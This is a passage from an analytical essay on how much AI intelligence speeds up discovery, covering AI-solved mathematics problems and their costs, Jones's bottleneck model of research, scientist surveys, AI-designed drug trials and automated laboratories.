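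The August figure of $200 per result also leaves out failed attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that at most 1 to 5 percent of the attempts had worked. If each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost was $4,000 to $20,000 per result, about what a full solution cost in October.

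Even $17,000 is only about two months' pay for a mathematician who earns $100,000 a year, and few mathematicians solve a long-standing problem every two months. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the model and what people could have done with a similar effort. In thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the statistician Nate Silver asks what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same money and strong incentives to concentrate on proofs. thezvi guesses that extra money would achieve little in the short term, since good mathematicians are scarce, already work hard and take years to train.

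Success rates also depend on the choice of problems. The link collection Backlist quotes Google DeepMind's report that an earlier agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 percent) for a few hundred dollars per problem. The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9 percent) from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

Famous problems are not always the hardest for AI. The October release includes results on 90 of the top 500 open problems, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI tried all 500, its model made progress on 18 percent of them, compared with 8 percent of the others. Famous problems may have a larger literature for the model to draw on, or they may be broad enough that a special case counts as progress.

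### Better judgment or more search

A model could solve more problems because it is better at judging which ideas are promising, or because it has the computation to try more of them. The October release doesn't include enough information to distinguish these explanations, because one model did all the work and OpenAI did not publish how much computation was used on each problem.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a better test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalog of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI let each of five models try every problem once, capped each try at $300 and three days of work, and counted only solutions with a valid Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

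Epoch AI's later attempts strengthened the original result of two successes against none, which was weak evidence by itself. Across the original and later attempts, Astra solved one of those two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, never spending more than $271. The other models failed all eight of their attempts at the same problems, with $300 each. If the five models had been equally able, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than 1 in 1,000.

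Like METR's speedrun experiment, this is good evidence of a return to intelligence. But the gap may partly reflect skill at writing Lean, since writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the number of problems Astra had solved from two to five. Total spending, including failed attempts, rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000. The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each. Spending 11 times as much produced 2.5 times as many solutions, a rate of about 30 percent more solutions for each doubling of the budget. Five solutions are too few for a precise estimate, and Epoch AI varied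 the set-up between attempts, but the returns to computation look steeply diminishing. All 172 attempts at the other 63 problems failed.

An earlier contest supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In February, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed its internal model had solved at least five, and that weaker public models offered proofs of all ten, only two of which were correct. But OpenAI's attempt lasted a week and involved human experts, so the attempts differed in more than the strength of the model. Even without that problem, the difference between five and two correct out of ten could easily be chance.

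Computation probably mattered much more for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI used the same model as in October, but if the effort cost even $1 million, it used at least 1,000 times as much computation as an average October result. We don't know whether a single agent could have found the proof in a few hours or days.

The Riemann proof also depended on a mathematician's judgment. Alpöge had noticed that two very different ideas worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one. Claude then supplied tens of steps that astonished him. In a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Nobody has published a run of Claude without Alpöge, or of Alpöge with a weaker model, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

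### Problems that nobody had asked a model to solve

Older models could solve some of the same problems. After OpenAI announced its August results, people used ordinary chats with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both already public, to prove that non-sofic groups exist. thezvi takes this as a sign that many proofs could have been found earlier if someone had asked a model for them. thezvi also reports that before the October release, one user's agents had solved some of the same problems with public models.

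Repeating a discovery is easier than making it, even for a model that hasn't seen the proof. Before August, a mathematician interested in non-sofic groups might have spent years trying to prove that they don't exist. Anyone who gave a model the problem afterward knew which answer to aim for and that the effort was likely to succeed.

Many open problems had also received little attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom's site changed 111 Erdős problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone updating the list. In November 2026, volunteers connected their AI subscriptions to the site Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 solutions within days. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* (Tom's Guide) says that many were minor questions about number sequences and that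 some agents had solved a misstated version of the problem.

We should therefore be wary of raw counts, since part of the increase came from people asking models more questions. This explanation is much weaker for djbinder's list, which contains the problems mathematicians discuss most, and it can't account for the Riemann hypothesis. It also doesn't explain Epoch AI's results, because all five models received the same 68 questions.

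OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the roughly 3,600 problems that its model failed to solve. If the next model solved 30 percent of them with the same prompt, the same three hours and the same computation per hour, that would be one of the best measurements of returns to intelligence so far. The list would also show whether failures are concentrated in fields where progress needs new concepts.

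### How much the models owe to mathematicians

The models learned mathematics from people, and sometimes it is easy to trace a technique they use to particular mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative.

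The mathematician Stephen Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his research in its August result on sphere packing. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting August results used recent human ideas without proper credit. OpenAI had first announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but it later changed the wording.

The model deserves less credit for the discovery if a human expert had recently taken most of the steps. But no mathematician had used Sauer's published trick to solve those two problems. Most human discoveries also combine existing ideas, as Muthukrishna and Henrich argue, so a result that borrows an idea can still count as a discovery.

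Broad training makes the source of a model's advantage less clear. A model trained on nearly every published paper may find a connection simply because its training covered both halves, like one of Henrich's well-connected Butterflies. Breadth of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since Astra beat other models that were also trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. Separating the effect of knowledge from that of intelligence would require training a strong and a weak model on exactly the same papers.

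### Solved problems and understanding

Many mathematicians object to counting solved problems at all. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, an open problem is valuable mainly because people develop new ideas while they struggle with it. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering.

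After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medalists published an open letter warning that AI companies might close lines of inquiry too early by using open problems as tests. More than 8,000 of their colleagues signed it. Tao, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, has a related worry that companies are mining the supply of good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand.

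Part of this disagreement is about what mathematics is for, which no evidence can settle. But whether AI proofs lead to new mathematics is a factual question, and some already have. Within a week of the unit distance result, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from that result. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof begins with one of OpenAI's October results.

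It is too early to tell how typical these cases are. Hairer, who signed the letter and advises OpenAI, thinks a problem's real importance depends on the new research its solution makes possible. Mathematicians have had only weeks to explore most of the October papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas could do many new things with them.

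Human reading time becomes a bottleneck when the goal is to understand a proof. The Week puts the Riemann proof at 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer. At the same number of lines per page, the shorter version would take about three weeks to read. Lean code is hard to learn from even when it is short, but cutting the proof to less than half a percent of its original length shows that reading time can fall quickly.

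If AI systems could build on each other's results, slow human readers would delay further discovery much less. Aaronson raises the possibility of letting AI understand and apply the new ideas, though he would prefer to keep people at the center. AI systems already build on each other's work to some extent. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the October release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

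## What AI has done in experimental science, and what holds it back

Nobody can find out whether a drug works until someone takes it. The experimental sciences, unlike mathematics, therefore show how much intelligence is worth when other inputs are also scarce.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He lists five things that would hold it back.

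Slow experiments are one thing that holds AI back. Many have to be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. Ten three-month experiments in a row take two and a half years, even if the scientist plans each one instantly.

A lack of data may also limit discovery. Particle physicists have more theories than they can test because accelerators produce too little of the data needed to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could hardly predict them. People impose limits too, since a trial needs volunteers and a regulator's permission. Finally, intelligence cannot change the laws of physics.

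Amodei still expects intelligence to matter a great deal. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could direct laboratories as well as analyze data. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual speed. He doesn't calculate this figure from the five limits, so it is hard to tell how much weight he gave each.

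### An average that punishes the weakest task

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to do the calculation. He treats research as a set of tasks, such as forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and analyzing the results. With *n* equally important tasks, the rate of progress is proportional to

((*r*₁^*q* + *r*₂^*q* + … + *r*ₙ^*q*)/*n*)^(1/*q*)

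where *r*₁ is the output of the first task, *r*₂ the output of the second, and so on. The bottleneck parameter *q* determines how far a weak task holds back the rest. Suppose a project has two tasks, and a machine raises the output of one from 1 to 100 while the other stays at 1.

| Bottleneck parameter *q* | Kind of average | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 |
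| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 |
| Minus infinity | Smallest value | 1 |

The harmonic average works like the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 1 kilometer per hour and the other half at 100 averages only 1.98, because the slow half takes nearly all the time.

In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among its tasks to make progress as fast as possible. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on staff, so he assumes that the other third pays for machines. Suppose *q* is −1 and machines become infinitely good at everything they do now. Their tasks took a third of the time, so finishing them instantly makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move its machine budget to the human tasks, which makes those 1.5 times as fast. Together, these changes make progress 2.25 times as fast.

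Much of that third pays for buildings, chemicals and microscopes, which AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, even infinite intelligence would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

AI makes a much bigger difference if it also takes over tasks that people do now. If AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks, and the remaining tasks accounted for a fraction *f* of the original spending, progress is (1/*f*)^(1 − 1/*q*) times as fast. If AI does all the machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones, *f* is one half and progress is 4 times as fast. If it instead does 90 percent of the human ones, *f* is one fifteenth and progress is 225 times as fast.

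The figure of 225 depends on every microscope and particle accelerator also becoming infinitely productive. Jones warns that such gains are harder to reach if laboratory equipment doesn't improve. Under his formula, progress is 18 times as fast if AI does 90 percent of human tasks but only half of the machine tasks. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *q*.

| Tasks at which AI is infinitely good | *q* = −0.5 | *q* = −1 | *q* = −2 |
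|---|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 |
| All machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Half of machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 79 | 18 | 8.9 |
| All machine tasks, 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is about what Amodei expects in biology. With *q* at −1, AI would have to take over more than half of the tasks people do now to reach that speed, however intelligent it was. If laboratory equipment stayed the same, AI would have to take over about 78 percent of those tasks.

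Taking over more tasks also reduces how good AI has to be at them. Jones assumes that machines now do half of all research tasks. If they took over 60 percent of the tasks humans still do, they would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach the tenfold target. If they took over 80 percent, about 10 times would be enough.

Even the smallest of these gains would matter over time. If productivity growth rose to about 1.44 times its current rate, from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would multiply nearly 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

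But all these figures describe the initial jump in speed, and progress slows again if problems keep getting harder. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy implies that a single tenfold increase in research input would eventually leave productivity only about twice as high as it would otherwise be. Their estimate for chips, where problems get harder much more slowly, implies a gain of about 100,000-fold.

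### How well the model fits real research

Jones takes the value of −1 from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared the success of joint work with the team members' records in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. A team's results were usually closer to those of its weaker members. The parameter was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field.

This evidence is about people with different records and may not apply to a machine that takes over a task. Professors may also give students the less promising projects, which would make weaker members appear to hold teams back more than they do. The exact value of *q* matters because changing it from −1 to −0.5 makes the largest gain in the table 15 times as large.

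Jones also gives the example of inverting a large matrix, which would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. This does suggest strong bottlenecks. However, economists never spent much time inverting huge matrices by hand, because they didn't attempt studies that needed it. Faster computing mostly let them ask new questions, which the model can't represent because its list of tasks is fixed. Similarly, the telescope let astronomers discover the moons of Jupiter, which no amount of observation with the naked eye would have found.

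A more serious objection is that better thinking can remove the need for some experiments. In protein design, better software reduced the number of laboratory tests per success from about 100 to about two, without making any single test faster. In Jones's terms, this makes a laboratory task 50 times as productive. Suppose AI did half of the machine tasks and 90 percent of the human ones, and better planning made the remaining equipment ten times as productive. Progress would then be about 70 times as fast, instead of 18 times.

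Planning can't replace every experiment. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) asks what would limit science if AI could do nearly all the scientific work that can be done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. He expects the scarce inputs to be good choices of question, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He largely accepts the objection that AI would also make it cheaper to choose questions and check conclusions, but replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

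### What scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, this is like having 18 percent more time for everything else.

About 41 percent of respondents also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do very well still hold back discovery. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey found AI less helpful in the laboratory.

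More ideas from AI can help a laboratory even if its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number of new ideas from 12 to 30. The backlog then grows ten times as fast, but the laboratory can test the best third of its ideas instead of the best five-sixths. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve and the laboratory can rank them perfectly, the average idea it tests improves from 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. If its ranking is no better than chance, it gains nothing. The value of extra ideas therefore depends on how well scientists, or their AI, can judge them before testing.

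The hours saved are also uncertain because the scientists estimated them themselves, and because Google, which ran the survey with MIT FutureTech, sells AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

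Records of scientists' AI use fit the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists followed up on the AI's answer after about a third of requests. They often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when exploring new directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

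More papers don't necessarily mean more discovery. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. The threefold difference in papers may not all be due to AI, since productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. The study also found that the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63 percent as AI use spread, because AI-assisted work clustered where data were plentiful. Their review found no similar gain in novelty or breakthroughs.

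Checking AI's output also takes time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, about ten times the rate in 2023. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams working under time pressure all reported that AI produced results faster than they could evaluate them. They logged 33 uses of AI but recorded what they did with the result for only six. This is weak evidence, because the teams may have used other results without recording it.

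### AI-designed drugs in trials

Phase I trials check a new drug's safety and dosage in a few dozen people, and Phase II trials look for early signs that it works. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for drugs discovered with AI. In Phase I, 21 of 24 (88 percent) succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate.

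The numbers are small, and with 4 successes in 10 the true rate could be from about 12 to 74 percent. But the pattern makes sense. Chemists have a lot of data about which molecules are toxic or break down too quickly in the body, so a model can learn to avoid them. They have much less data on whether acting on a particular protein will cure a disease in people. If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 50 to 88 percent and changed nothing else, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce about 1.75 times as many medicines.

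One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In 2025 it reported a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 milliliters. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial will have to confirm the benefit.

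Leung (2026), in *AI adoption hits 72 percent in pharmaceutical R&D*, reports a further analysis of rentosertib in which patients appeared to have become biologically younger on six "aging clocks", which estimate a person's age from biological measurements. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody has shown that the patients will live longer.

Leung also reports a June 2026 survey by Citi Research of 50 American executives who plan research technology for drug companies. Of these, 72 percent were already scaling up their use of AI, and 26 percent had spent over $50 million on AI drug discovery in the past year. Seventy percent expected AI to improve success rates most in identifying targets, but only 10 percent expected it to have a meaningful effect on Phase III trials. These answers are hard to reconcile if many late failures come from choosing the wrong target, but they make more sense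 if the executives expect better targets to help mainly by eliminating bad drugs before Phase III.

Suppose a successful drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. Even instant discovery would only cut the total from twelve years to eight. But if better judgment raised the success rate of drugs entering trials from one in ten to one in five, companies would get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials. AI has clearly improved the choice of molecules, but there is still little evidence that it has improved the choice of targets.

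### Automated laboratories and new materials

If laboratory work is the bottleneck, robots could speed it up. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes the Cloud Lab that Ginkgo Bioworks opened in March 2026. Scientists describe an experiment in plain language, and an AI agent immediately quotes a price for running it on Ginkgo's automated equipment. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to help most where samples and procedures are standard, and much less in fields that depend on rare events or large facilities.

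AI can improve laboratory methods too. R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI's value in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 helped make molecular cloning, a way of copying pieces of DNA in living cells, 79 times as efficient. That could help a great deal when DNA is scarce, but it would save little time in a laboratory that already gets as many copies as it needs.

The 1 percent in the article's title comes from a poll by the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences nonprofit. Asked where AI was delivering value, 54 percent of respondents chose regulatory documents, 21 percent research analysis, 13 percent automating workflows and experiments, and 1 percent the wet lab, where scientists handle liquids and living material. The answers total 89 percent, so each person probably chose only one. If so, the poll shows that few respondents think AI is most useful in the wet lab, though the others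 may still think it has some value there.

Computers can predict new materials much faster than laboratories can try to make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable. The same year, researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had tried to make 58 materials in 17 days and succeeded with 41. At that rate, A-Lab would need about 300 years to try each of GNoME's crystals once.

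Even A-Lab's 41 successes were uncertain. In 2024 a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reexamined the data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought many of the products were probably known compounds that the automated analysis had misidentified. The robots made materials faster, but people still had to work out what those materials were.

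Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

### More reasoning or better data

An AI may also fall short before laboratory work begins. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, wrote 1,125 questions based on real research projects. The best models scored 71 percent in biology, 75 percent in materials science, and 60 percent in both chemistry and physics. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 86 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of general science questions.

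Song and colleagues then varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering.

| Field | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70% | 69% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 60% |
| Materials science | 74% | 75% |
| Physics | 58% | 60% |

They concluded that extra reasoning was bringing diminishing returns. The average gain was only about 2 points, but the margin of error was up to about 4 points, so the true gain could be larger. The 7-point rise in chemistry doesn't look much like a plateau. Reasoning also helped a lot at lower levels. A DeepSeek model without reasoning was right 65 percent of the time when asked whether a molecule met a standard rule for oral drugs, and a version with reasoning was right every time.

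The results are weak evidence about the limits of reasoning because they cover models from 2025, which companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. In Metaculus's spring 2026 forecasting tests, longer reasoning still helped all eight of the newer models compared.

The differences between tasks may matter more. GPT-5 scored 85 percent at planning how to synthesize a molecule but only 23 percent at working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. The ordinary average is 54 percent, but the harmonic average is 36 percent, so the weaker skill would severely limit a project that needed both.

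Models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes. In chemistry and physics, the scores of any two of the four leading models had a correlation above 0.8 across tasks. Consulting several models would therefore help less than if their mistakes were unrelated. Song and colleagues think the likely cause is similar training data. If so, the shared weakness would be more a problem of missing information than a limit on intelligence.

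In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) directly tested how training data affects a model's capacity for discovery. Their theory starts with an old statistical rule. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees are the only one of their species so far, the next bird has roughly a 20 percent chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if many facts in a training set appear only once, many related facts are probably missing from it. A model trained on that set should put more probability on things it has never seen, and some of those will be discoveries.

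Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two small models on equal-sized sets of materials with different shares of one-off examples. The models then had to use clues about elements, properties and structure to identify materials added to a public database after the training data ended. The larger the share of one-off examples, the more materials the models identified. The same was true when the models had to find changes to DNA that would produce a desired level of gene activity.

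Longer reasoning raised the number of successes, but one-off examples helped just as consistently, so better data and more reasoning seem to help separately. The benefit of one-off examples remained when every training set covered the same number of combinations of elements, so variety alone didn't explain it. Training on DNA alone did not help a model find materials, so there was no sign of a general ability to make discoveries that transfers between fields.

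These tests measured rediscovery, because the models had to match an answer already recorded. The method would miss an equally good material that wasn't in the database. The results are also weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use for research.

The theory also implies that a model guessing about unknown materials will make false claims as well as discoveries. If half its plausible guesses are true, it makes one false claim for each discovery. If a tenth are true, it makes nine. Each false claim may lead to a failed experiment.

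### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to improve trials, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

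Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields without clear tests, but it could soon be out of date. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment regularly with better models.

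Amodei's essay contains the best reply to the argument about institutions. He points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect a benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If a drug shifts the average patient by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the drug is twice as effective, about 100 per group are enough. A better scientist could therefore shorten trials by finding better drugs, without any change in the rules.

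This reply is weaker for safety. If a side effect affects 1 person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case, however effective the drug is. If the harm takes five years to appear, the trial has to last at least five years. A very good simulation of the human body might eventually replace some of these tests, but scientists would first need data from real patients to show it was reliable.

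The history of Covid vaccines supports both sides. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorized it 11 months later, after a trial with about 30,000 people. New vaccines had usually taken around ten years, so governments and companies can move much faster when they have a strong enough reason. But making and testing the vaccine still took about 170 times as long as designing it.
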